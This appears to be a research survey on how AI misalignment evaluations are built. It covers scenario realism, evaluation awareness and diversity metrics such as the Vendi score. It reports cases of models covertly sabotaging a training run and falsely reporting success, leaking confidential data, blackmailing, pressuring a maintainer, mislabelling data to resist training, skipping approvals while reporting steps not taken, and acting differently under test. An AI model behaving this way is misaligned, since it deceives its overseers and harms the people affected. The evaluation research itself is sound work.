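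The changes researchers made to make the scenarios more realistic are better evidence of what the scenarios lack. Ahlqvist and colleagues had models criticise simulated audits for looking artificial and revised the audits in response. The revised audits were longer, more gradual and less overt. They put less pressure on the target, gave it a human it could reach, and included approval steps in their system prompts. Anthropic made similar changes when it edited its seeds by hand. It removed wording that implied a lack of oversight and made the opportunity for misconduct less obvious and later in the conversation.

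The conditions missing from generated scenarios are fairly mundane. In ordinary use, somebody answers the phone, a manager has to approve the change, or the inbox is full of messages unrelated to the task. A deadline can slip by a day, a mistake can be undone, and the agent can say it isn't sure what the user wants. Most often, the job involves no conflict at all. These conditions could considerably affect the behaviour rate, because several of them give the target an easy alternative to misbehaving.

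### What the Agentic Misalignment reports claim about frequency

In the text of the 2025 report reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), the researchers say that models from every major provider they tested showed at least some willingness to engage in harmful behaviour such as blackmail or corporate espionage, but that they knew of no such case in real deployments. There may have been cases they didn't know about, but the experimental rates can't be read as how often people were seeing such behaviour in real use.

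In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) continued the research with new scenarios. To find them, they thought of ways an agent might do harm, wrote these up as simulated deployments, ran them with Petri, and read the transcripts. When a transcript showed a clear failure, it became a case study. They then ran the same scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models, and a GPT-5.5 judge sorted the outcomes.

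In one scenario, the target is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The project will remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the agent has already objected twice. The project lead has restricted its posting rights, and the training run is due to start that night with safety checks disabled. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of 20 trials, 11 times covertly. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe at length, it replaced the approved data with zeros and reported that the training run had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 trials. Many of those ten did block or alter the training run without permission, but they told the team.

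Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models. They had revised this scenario repeatedly against a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for some other model could mean only that nobody looked for the version of the plot in which it would fail. Even in that exact scenario, a model with no failures in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 16%, the upper end of the 95% interval that the researchers use.

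Small changes to a plot can also change how often a behavior occurs. In another scenario, the target believes that its company is about to publish a misleading safety claim. The 13 models tested sent confidential information outside the company in 9 of 260 runs, and Opus 4.5 never did. In earlier versions of the seed, a human colleague was a more active go-between, and Opus 4.5 leaked information more often.

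The researchers describe their frequencies as rough estimates from a search for interesting failures, and they call the case studies "early warning signs". They can also point to a real incident, which was not possible in the 2025 report. An agent running on OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One incident doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can attack a person outside a test, over something as undramatic as a rejected code change.

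### The chimpanzee comparison and the stress-test reply

Researchers within the field have sharply criticised these scenarios. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. Those attempts seemed to work until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting his signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research risks similar mistakes because it relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has weak theory, and describes models as if they had human intentions.

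Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers give a model a goal, build an unethical route to it, and call the result scheming when the model takes that route. According to the blackmail study's published supplementary materials, the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such experiments show that models can produce harmful behaviour, but argue that they reveal little about how common it is, because nobody knows whether the model would have done the same in a less contrived situation.

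Some results may be alarming only because of the scenario's story. If researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, it may waver between the two, and readers worry about an AI that resists shutdown. A model told to recommend dessert A, but given information that dessert B is better, may waver in the same way. If it wavers equally often in both cases, contradictory instructions explain most of the shutdown result. An evaluator can test this by writing a mundane version of each dramatic scenario, with the same conflict but nothing menacing.

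Researchers who build these scenarios can reply that the scenarios are stress tests, meant to find rare and severe failures rather than measure how common they are. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an insider-trading experiment that was presented as an existence proof, not as evidence of how likely the behavior is. This is the same argument as the one for oversampling, and it is strongest for very rare failures. Suppose an agent handles a million sessions a day and does something disastrous in one of every 100,000. That would be ten disasters a day, but a random sample of 1,000 sessions would have only about a 1% chance of containing one.

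The existence-proof argument answers the complaint about prevalence, provided that nobody later quotes the rate as a prevalence estimate. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the model may simply be doing what the prompt asks, because an existence proof is useful only if it shows the behavior people fear. When Wang and colleagues made their instruction vaguer, the misalignment rate fell by 26 points, which suggests that a sizeable part of the original 70.3% was instruction-following.

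Control conditions can separate these possibilities, as one of the 2026 experiments shows. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". They varied only what the prompt said about how the labels would be used. When the prompt said that non-compliant transcripts would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt said the reverse, so that a wrong label would have worked against refusals, the model gave the wrong label in 3.3% of calls.

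The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence must account for most of the difference. The researchers picked transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance, subjects on which Claude models often take a moral stand, so the 74.4% doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use either. But the comparison doesn't depend on the transcripts being typical, or on dramatic details such as an affair, a locked room or a seven-minute deadline.

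### Attempts to remove the theatre

Most work on making scenarios less theatrical aims only to reduce evaluation awareness, a target's recognition that it is in a test, rather than to match ordinary use. Following earlier work, Anthropic separates two sources of this awareness. Some cues come from the task, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, and removing them would defeat the purpose of the seed. Others come from the environment, such as implausible users, tool replies that contradict each other, or bait that the auditor has obviously planted, and these are mostly avoidable. Petri 2.0 is designed to remove the environmental cues but keep the task cues, including the scenario's central conflict.

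Anthropic tested a realism filter and edited seeds as ways to make target models less likely to say they are being evaluated. At every turn, the filter uses a model to check the auditor's message before the target sees it, and asks for a rewrite if the message looks implausible. The tests covered ten targets, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the median relative drop in openly stated evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the filter, 21.7% with the edited seeds and 47.3% with both.

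Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The researchers concluded from the transcripts that this was probably because some targets had missed the planted opportunity, which now appeared later and among mundane material. A lower score of this kind is weak evidence of how the target would behave if it came across the opportunity.

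Ahlqvist and colleagues went further with two techniques. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next action, and a second copy of the target explains how to make the draft look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and a copy of the target chooses between the old and new versions. In the main configuration, four drafts each go through two rounds of refinement, and the resulting versions compete in a knockout. The auditor repeats this procedure for each of its turns, up to 30 in an audit.

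The other technique, DISH, applies to coding agents. It runs the target inside the real software people use it with, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, so the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are genuine. The auditor has to invent only the user and the tool results.

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the effect with the realism win rate. A judge, here another copy of the target, compares an audit transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic of the two. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. The real transcripts were 20 chatbot conversations from a public collection and 20 Claude Code sessions donated by safety researchers. The table gives their results for critique refinement on 149 general seeds and for DISH on 24 coding seeds.

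| Target | General seeds, Petri alone | With critique refinement | Coding seeds, Petri alone | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Every figure rises, though among the DISH results only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. Combining both techniques gave the highest win rate on the coding seeds for every target, but the rate for GPT-5.5 was still only 9%.

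Targets also stopped saying they suspected a test well before the audits became convincing. In a variant with eleven rounds of refinement, the score for stated evaluation awareness on Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 19% to under 1%. The audits' realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so when asked directly, the model still judged the real transcript more realistic 89% of the time.

The realism win rate is an imperfect measure of drama because a judge can sometimes identify the audit from its topic alone, as when it compares an attempted self-exfiltration with a question about a spreadsheet. Even a perfect simulation of a rare event might lose, because rare events look out of place beside ordinary ones. To control for topic, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even with the task held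 fixed, the best single technique scored below 20% on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Subject matter therefore can't explain the whole gap, and some of it must come from how the auditor simulates the user and the tools.

Audits also followed their seeds less closely as critique refinement made them more realistic, a drawback that is hard to avoid. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73, and it fell less for the other targets. GPT-5.5's drop was largely due to the copy of GPT-5.5 that gave feedback, since only 9% of its critiques mentioned the seed's purpose, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Realism also improved on the seeds where adherence barely changed, so lower adherence doesn't explain the gains. But the researchers found that realism usually conflicts with the intended test, as one would expect if the test is part of what makes the scenario unusual.

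### Subtler audits move models in different directions

If drama simply provoked misbehaviour, removing it would lower every model's score. Ahlqvist and colleagues found mixed results. Petri's judge gives each transcript a score for how concerning the target's behaviour is overall. With critique refinement, that score rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. The changes were modest shifts across many transcripts, and nobody validated this particular score against human labels. The eleven-round variant also raised it, from 10% to 18% on Sonnet 4.6 and from 23% to 36% on Claude Haiku 4.5. (These are average scores on a rescaled range, so 18% doesn't mean that 18% of runs went wrong.)

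The audits had changed in the same way for every target, so the difference came from how the targets responded. GPT-5.5's original score came largely from drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these actions when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human it could reach. The realistic audits never combined those conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

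Sonnet 4.6 had mostly refused in the original audits, where the harm was explicit. It complied more often when a plausible colleague introduced the harm gradually as part of routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 became more willing to agree with a sympathetic user who pushed back. In long tasks, it also skipped approvals and reported steps it hadn't taken. For the Claude models, the more dramatic original audits had missed failures that seem much more likely than blackmail in ordinary use.

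Evaluation awareness may also make a target behave either better or worse. The usual worry is that a target behaves better when it suspects a test, and there is some evidence of this in Claude models. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%. Google DeepMind found a different pattern in Gemini. Its researchers ran the blackmail scenario, a number-guessing task in which the model can cheat, and 40 tasks in which a goal conflicts with an ethical rule, such as completing a clinic's patient records before an audit with some of the data missing. A judge then read Gemini's full reasoning for signs that it regarded the situation as artificial.

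Gemini behaved unethically almost as often in runs where it showed clear signs of suspecting the scenario was artificial as it did overall. It misbehaved less than usual when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more than usual when its reasoning described a puzzle or a role-play without real consequences. The researchers don't claim that these interpretations caused the behaviour, and in some runs Gemini was confused, identifying a safety test and failing it anyway. Still, if the pattern holds, a dramatic scenario can raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour, so that rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate in deployment.

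Another study of Gemini agents had similar results. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) built *Gram*, an auditing framework similar to Petri. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that Gram's auditor has instructions to observe the target rather than attack it. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues' summary, more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to near zero. That fits Google DeepMind's experience that it is very hard to get models to do anything concerning without some drama. Its best examples began with surprising behaviour people reported from real use, and most had plausible innocent explanations, such as ambiguous instructions or well-meant but poor judgement.

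A near-zero misbehaviour rate in a quiet scenario can mean that the drama had been causing the misbehaviour, or that the target never found its opportunity to misbehave, as happened with some of the edited Petri seeds. Evaluators can often tell which by checking in the transcripts whether the target opened the file or read the message that contained the opportunity, and reporting the rate separately for the runs in which it did.

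## Measuring diversity and coverage

Evaluators can't identify repeated or missing kinds of scenario from any single transcript, so they need metrics computed over the whole set. Diversity measures compare the scenarios with one another, while coverage measures compare them with a reference, such as a sample of real sessions. Diversity is easier to report because it requires only the scenarios, but a diverse suite can still omit nearly everything the agent does in real use.

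### Comparing the scenarios with one another

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides the vague term "diversity" into three components that come from outside language research. Variety is the number of categories in a set, balance is how evenly the items fall into them, and disparity is how far apart the categories are. A suite with 20 scenario families has more variety than one with four. If 85 of its 100 scenarios belong to one family, its balance is poor. If every family concerns an AI that is about to be replaced, the suite's disparity is low however many families it has.

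The measures that take the least compute count n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU is the average n-gram overlap among the texts. Both detect copied sentences and stock phrases, but they miss a plot that recurs in different words, as in GPT-4's continuations of the Kafka story.

Embeddings partly avoid this problem because they reflect meaning more than wording. The usual measure is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs in the set, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it on 160 scenarios in which several agents share a workplace task but hold different private information. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 scenarios for each of eight sectors, such as healthcare, defence and finance. The 12,720 pairs had a mean similarity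 of 0.42, and YS and colleagues concluded that the set had little redundancy.

That average combines 0.66 for pairs within a sector and 0.39 for pairs from different sectors. Only 1,520 pairs, or 12%, come from the same sector, so the 0.42 mostly reflects differences between sectors, such as healthcare and defence. The researchers chose the sectors, and the text they embedded included the sector's name along with the goal and the agents' roles and objectives, so some of the difference did not come from the generator. The 0.66 is a better guide to how much the generator repeats itself, though it would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for 20 human-written scenarios from one sector.

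Four people then reviewed the scenarios for logical faults, such as a goal that an agent could never reach. Each read a different set of 40, and together they found four errors. Their checklist had no question about repeated plots, and a plot that appeared once in each set would have been hard to notice anyway.

Mean similarity also has weaknesses that no choice of embedding can fix. Friedman and Dieng (2022) show in *The Vendi Score* that it becomes less sensitive to added variety as a set gets more varied. If a set has m equally common families with no similarity between them, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/m (counting each item's pairing with itself). Going from two families to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975.

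An alternative is to sort the scenarios into clusters and calculate the entropy of the clusters' shares, H = −Σ c log c, where c is the share of the set in each cluster. The exponential of H is an effective number of clusters. It equals the actual number when all clusters are the same size, and falls towards 1 as the scenarios concentrate in one cluster. The result depends heavily on the clustering. K-means, a common method, requires the evaluator to choose the number of clusters, so if that number is ten, it will divide a hundred versions of one plot into ten groups.

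### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's own measure gives an effective number without any clustering. The evaluator chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical scenarios and 0 for unrelated ones, and fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair. (The function must also be positive semidefinite, a technical condition that cosine similarity meets.) The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

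where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares, each giving the weight of one independent direction in which the set varies. If all the scenarios are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If all of them are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

For example, a hypothetical suite might have 100 scenarios in four unrelated families, with 85 in one family, five in each of the others, and identical scenarios within each family. K then consists of four blocks of ones, and the nonzero eigenvalues of K/n are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is 0.138 + 3 × 0.150, or about 0.59, and its exponential is about 1.8. The suite is therefore as diverse as one with about 1.8 completely different scenarios. With 25 scenarios in each family, the score would be 4.

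Unlike mean similarity, the Vendi score reflects how features combine. Friedman and Dieng demonstrate this with coloured shapes, and the same applies to scenarios. Suppose two scenarios get half a point of similarity for sharing an industry and half a point for sharing a plot. In one suite, every hospital scenario is about blackmail and every bank scenario is about a leak. In another, both plots occur equally often in both industries. Mean similarity is 0.5 for both suites, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.8 for the second.

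The formula gives little weight to rare families. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to other "orders", which change how much rare items count. For order q, the score is (Σ λᵢ^q) raised to the power 1/(1 − q), and the original formula is the limit as q approaches 1. The 85/5/5/5 suite scores 2.5 at order 0.5, 1.8 at order 1, 1.4 at order 2 and 1.2 at order infinity, where only the largest family matters. An evaluator looking for rare families should probably use a low order, and anyone reporting a Vendi score should state its order.

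### One plot in a hundred settings

All of these measures can rate a suite as diverse even if it repeats one plot in a hospital, a bank and a shipping company. The words differ, so n-gram overlap is low. The topics differ too, so the embeddings are fairly far apart, and a clustering algorithm will probably group the scenarios by industry.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a generator writes 100 versions of a story in which an assistant reads in somebody's email that it will be replaced. Changing the industry and names brings the similarity of every pair down to 0.4, slightly below the average for SOTOPIA-TOM. The Vendi score would be about 30, even though there is only one plot. With 1,000 versions at the same similarity, it would be about 123. Because the score rises with the size of the suite as well as its variety, evaluators should compare only suites of equal size, using the same similarity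 function.

The remedy is to measure similarity between plots, which the Vendi score allows because the evaluator supplies the similarity function. A model can reduce each scenario to an outline of the agent's task, the obstacle and the tempting option, leaving out names and industry. If the outlines in this example have a similarity of 0.95, the score for the 100 scenarios falls from 30 to about 1.5. Somebody should check a few outlines by hand, since a summarising model can also make different plots sound alike. Xu and colleagues' method for stories, which checks whether the same events recur in new continuations, is another way to compare plots rather than wording. A team that raises Bloom's diversity setting needs a check like this to tell whether it got new plots or only new industries.

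Published benchmarks don't establish which diversity measure is best for this purpose. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures. For each of the three components of diversity, they built five datasets of 10,000 items in which only that component changed, then checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several others on all three components. Graph entropy, which links the embeddings into a graph and computes an entropy from it, did best overall. Changes in disparity were the hardest to detect, and changes were harder to detect in real text than in simulated data.

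The categories in the real text were Wikipedia topics, though. A measure that is sensitive to changes of topic may also give a high score to scenarios that repeat one plot in different industries, because an industry is a topic. The benchmark is good evidence against relying on mean similarity, but it can't show that graph entropy would detect a repeated plot.

Su and colleagues also found that diversity metrics are often named inconsistently. "Remote-Clique", for example, means the sum of pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another. If papers give only a metric's name, their diversity figures may therefore not be comparable, even when the names match.

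### Measures of wording and measures of meaning

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares 12 diversity measures on sets of short sentences. In the main task, a model gets a few words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", and has to write sensible sentences that use them all. In one example, the embedding-based Vendi score was 2.69 for a set of sentences with different content and 1.92 for a set of near-paraphrases. Self-BLEU, reversed so that higher also means more diverse, gave the near-paraphrases the higher score, 0.59 compared with 0.49.

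The researchers used GPT-4o's ratings as the standard, and their tests of those ratings also indicate how well a model can judge diversity. When asked which of two sets was more diverse, GPT-4o picked the second 87% of the time, even though the order was random. The researchers therefore had it score each set separately from 1 to 5, and averaged five scores. On 70 pairs of sets, the resulting preferences matched those of five trained annotators 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their judgements are not a very firm standard for evaluating a model judge.

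The table shows how often some of the measures matched GPT-4o's judgment of which of two sets of sentences written by GPT-4-turbo was more diverse. The faulty sets contain nonsensical sentences or sentences whose nouns or words the researchers shuffled.

| Measure | All pairs | Well-written sets | Faulty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (3-grams) | 48.4% | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0% | 61.7% | 65.9% |
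| Vendi score from n-grams (order 1) | 49.0% | 73.4% | 28.8% |
| Mean embedding similarity | 76.9% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi score from embeddings (order 1) | 79.3% | 77.7% | 80.6% |

Over all pairs, the measures based on meaning performed much better than those based on wording. Much of their lead came from the faulty sets, because measures that count n-grams treat shuffled words as new content. Scenario generators seldom write scrambled sentences, so the results for well-written sets are more relevant. The lead was much smaller on those sets, and mean embedding similarity performed slightly worse than self-BLEU. The lead was larger for sentences written by a Llama model. In a different task, explaining why a statement makes no sense, the two kinds of measure performed nearly the same, at 74–77% for wording and 76–77% for meaning.

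Zhang, Peng and Bollegala recommend the content-based measures, and that seems right for scenarios too, because repeated plots come in varied wording. But the evidence comes from sets of four short sentences, while a suite may have a hundred scenarios of several pages each. GPT-4o's scale also defined diversity by content, from "highly redundant" to exploring a wide range of aspects of the theme, which favours content-based measures.

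On average, the measures also gave higher scores to the low-quality sets than to the well-written ones. A generator whose output becomes incoherent can therefore score as more diverse. Evaluators should report a quality measure alongside any diversity score, as Friedman and Dieng advise for their own score.

A judge's rating also has no unit. A Vendi score of 1.8 means that a suite amounts to roughly 1.8 different scenarios, but a judge could give 4 out of 5 to a suite with six plots or to one with sixty. A judge is more useful for narrow questions about pairs, such as whether two scenarios have the same plot. The answers can serve as the similarity function in a Vendi score, provided the resulting table meets the score's technical condition.

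### Diverse suites that cover almost nothing

A test suite can get the highest possible diversity score and still miss almost everything the target does. Suppose a generator writes 100 crises that have nothing in common, such as a reactor leak, a hostage negotiation and a forged will. Their mean similarity is 0 and their Vendi score is 100, the maximum for 100 scenarios. In the hypothetical deployment described earlier, 95% of tasks are routine, 4.9% have ambiguous instructions and 0.1% involve a sharp conflict. The suite covers at most the sharp conflicts, so it leaves out at least 99.9% of the deployment's tasks.

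A faithful sample of deployment can have a low diversity score because users often make similar requests. If we assume for simplicity that tasks of the same kind are identical and tasks of different kinds are unrelated, the deployment in this example has a Vendi score of 1.2, while the generated suite, with shares of 5%, 15% and 80%, has a score of 1.8. An evaluator who adjusted the generator to raise the diversity score could easily move the suite further from real use.

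Friedman and Dieng's score doesn't require a reference set, but to measure how well a suite represents deployment, evaluators need to compare it with one. Real sessions are the obvious choice, though support tickets or human-written test items can also serve.

**Counting over a taxonomy** means listing kinds of task, labelling the scenarios and the reference sessions by kind, and comparing each kind's share of the two sets. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the proportion of the suite that would have to change to match the reference. For the invented shares, this is half of 90 + 10.1 + 79.9, or 90%. Counts are easy to understand and show which scenarios to write next, such as the cultural questions missing from Bloom's political-bias sets.

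However, a count can't reveal a kind of task that the list leaves out. *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, for example, has scenarios for every entry in its own taxonomy but none for risk-free work. Counts also don't measure variety within a kind. Friedman and Dieng found that image generators that produced every labelled class in a dataset could still be less diverse than the dataset itself. Similarly, 50 scenarios under "ambiguous instructions" could all be about an unclear deadline.

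**Nearest-neighbour coverage.** This measure avoids fixed categories by working with distances between embeddings. Naeem and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for generative models. For each of the N reference sessions xᵢ, let rᵢ be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference sessions. Then

coverage = (1/N) × the number of xᵢ with at least one generated scenario within distance rᵢ.

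Xiao and colleagues used this kind of measure to get their coverage figures for simulated personas. Each reference session counts once, so common kinds of work carry more weight than rare ones, as they do in deployment.

Coverage depends on the sizes of the two sets, and even a perfect generator doesn't score 100%. Suppose there are 1,000 reference sessions, k is 5, and the 100 scenarios come from exactly the same distribution as the sessions. A session is uncovered if its five nearest neighbours, out of everything in both sets, are all reference sessions. The chance of that is about (1,000/1,100)⁵, or 62%, so the expected coverage is 38%. The invented suite with 80 crises would cover about 6%, assuming that its scenarios are realistic within each kind and that the kinds are well separated. That is still bad, but the gap is measured from 38%, not 100%. The simplest way to get this baseline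 is to set aside 100 real sessions and calculate their coverage of the rest.

An unusual session with no close neighbours has a large rᵢ, so a scenario quite unlike it can still count as covering it. Safety researchers often care most about these sessions and should look at them individually.

The evaluator trains a **classifier** to tell generated scenarios from reference scenarios, using equal numbers of each, and tests it on examples it hasn't seen. An accuracy near 50% means this classifier found no useful difference, and an accuracy near 100% means the sets hardly overlap in the features it used. In the invented example, guessing "real" for routine tasks and "generated" for everything else would be right 95% of the time. The realism win rate is a similar test on single pairs of transcripts, so it doesn't show which kinds of scenario are missing.

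High accuracy shows that the sets differ, but not whether the difference matters. The classifier may be using the fact that generated emails are always signed, or that real ones have more typing errors. Evaluators can remove some of these differences by putting both sets into one format first. They can also read the scenarios the classifier identifies most easily, or run the target on both sets and see whether its behaviour differs.

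### What Good-Turing estimates can tell an evaluator

A team without a reference might try to use the generated scenarios alone to estimate how much is missing. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is a statistical method for a similar problem. If n independent draws contain N₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the probability that the next draw will be of a new kind is about N₁/n. For example, if a generator has written 100 scenarios in 12 families, and four of those families have only one scenario each, the next scenario has about a 4% chance of belonging to a new family.

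It would be a mistake to conclude that the suite covers 96% of deployment. If the generator writes family i with probability pᵢ, the expected probability of all the families missing after n draws is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ,

and the expected value of N₁/n is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is nearly the same. That is why the estimate works, and it also shows the limit. Every term contains pᵢ, so a family that the generator never writes adds nothing to either sum. Routine work could make up 95% of deployment and the estimate would still be 4%, because the deployment distribution q appears nowhere in the calculation.

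The estimate is still useful for deciding when to stop. If it is 4%, another hundred scenarios from the same generator and prompt will mostly repeat known families, and the team would do better to change the prompt or the source material. The scenarios have to be generated independently, without earlier ones in the prompt. The team also has to define families sensibly. If it counts every difference in wording as a new family, each of the 100 scenarios is its own family and the estimate is 100%.

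Evaluators can also apply the method to the reference sample. If 1,000 randomly chosen real sessions include 150 kinds of task that occur only once, about 15% of real use consists of kinds of task missing from the sample. These sessions do come from q, so the estimate applies to deployment.

### Human-written and model-written questions in 2024

A 2024 study compared model-written questions with human-written ones in Anthropic's Advanced AI Risk dataset, published in 2022. The dataset has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as seeking power or wealth and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. One question is whether the model thinks it will ever be able to check its own code without anyone double-checking, and the possible answers are that human input is crucial or that this should start today. People wrote about a third of the questions, and a language model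 wrote the rest, with crowd workers checking samples. Both groups covered the same categories, so the researchers could use the human-written questions as a reference.

A simple linear classifier using embeddings of the questions separated the model-written from the human-written ones with 99% accuracy in the power-seeking category. The researchers had trouble telling the two apart when they read random examples. They prompted a model to describe the differences, and its suggestions were formality, readability, real-world context and a focus on particular topics. Formatting may also have helped the classifier, because the human-written questions had a consistent layout and the model-written ones had various headings and sometimes stray tags.

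The researchers then gave both sets of questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku and measured how often each model chose the answer matching the risky behaviour. This rate differed between the two sets by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. In the worst case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, so testing it with only one set could have led to a very different conclusion than testing it with the other.

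That extreme case needs some caution because the researchers also found reversed answer keys in the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories. A reversed key turns a true rate of 12% into 88%, so this error could produce such a gap without any difference in the questions' content. The averages are probably a better guide, since most of the 16 categories showed statistically significant differences.

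When the researchers generated new questions with a much newer model, the average gaps shrank to 2 or 3 points and the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%. These results also required topic instructions. The researchers had first extracted the main topics from the human-written questions, such as the appeal of power or the US presidency, and told the model to write about them, which made its questions more like the human-written ones. They dropped these instructions for their final dataset because the human-written questions didn't include every topic of interest.

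They also had reason not to copy the human questions too closely, because their judge, GPT-4o mini, gave the model-written questions a higher average quality score (8.1 out of 10) than the human-written ones (7.2). Example questions by Anthropic's own researchers scored 7.5. The judge and the generator came from different model families, which reduces the risk that the judge favoured its own style. A reference set can therefore be the right comparison in one respect and worse than the generated questions in another. Human-written questions also aren't a sample of deployment, so even a perfect match with them would show only that a model can replace the people who wrote them.

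The researchers also tried two diversity measures of their own, and both changed little between the original model-written questions and the new ones. The first, which compares the volume that the embeddings span with the volume of the whole embedding space, rose by 2.9% on average. The second, an entropy over eigenvalues much like the Vendi score, fell by 1%. The researchers said they weren't confident in either measure.

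The 23-point gap is not a reliable correction for rates from current agent evaluations, because the original generator was an internal Anthropic model from 2022, the two models tested are long out of date, and they answered questions about what they would do instead of acting. The procedure is still a good one for evaluators to copy, because running one target on both generated and reference scenarios shows directly whether differences between the sets affect the measured behaviour. Similar overall rates don't prove that the sets match, since differences in opposite directions can cancel out, so it is safer to compare the rates for each kind of scenario.

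### How often researchers measure any of this

Researchers who generate data for agents seem to rarely measure its diversity, and even more rarely test it against a reference distribution. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) audited six representative methods and found that only one explicitly reported diversity. That method turns text descriptions into traffic scenes, and its developers generated scenes repeatedly and calculated what proportion of the roads and the vehicles' types, actions and positions were unique. None of the six tested whether the distribution of its data matched a real one, although three reported partial substitutes, such as whether a scene fitted its description. Most measured success at the task instead.

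Six methods are too few to estimate how common the omission is, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues say their audit isn't meant to do so. The methods also come from robotics and simulations of physical systems, such as traffic and power grids, so none generates office scenarios to test whether an agent misbehaves. But a broader survey of the simulated environments in which developers train and test agents, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that researchers have established ways to check whether such environments are correct, but that the evaluation of their diversity, complexity and fidelity remains under-researched.

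## Widening the generator's range by prompting and search

A team with a repetitive suite can change how it prompts the generator, remove repeated scenarios, or search for scenarios unlike the ones it has. These methods add variety, and most take little effort. They also change how much weight each kind of scenario gets in the suite rate, which is easy to miss because nobody chooses the new weights deliberately.

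### Bloom's diversity setting

In Bloom, a researcher controls the variety of scenarios with a single number, called diversity. At a diversity of 0.2, a suite of 50 scenarios has ten base scenarios, and the generator writes four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues tested whether ratings from the meta-judge, the model that reports on the whole suite, would reflect changes in this setting. They generated suites of 50 conversations at six settings, all testing whether Claude Sonnet 4 goes along with a user's delusions. The meta-judge rated each suite's diversity from 1 to 10 without being given the setting, and its ratings followed the setting closely. For the less diverse suites, it gave the same rating in all three repetitions.

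So the meta-judge can distinguish ten scenarios in five versions each from fifty separate scenarios. This experiment doesn't test whether it can detect that the fifty separate scenarios share a plot, which is harder. The setting determines how many times the generator starts afresh, but it doesn't control how much the results differ.

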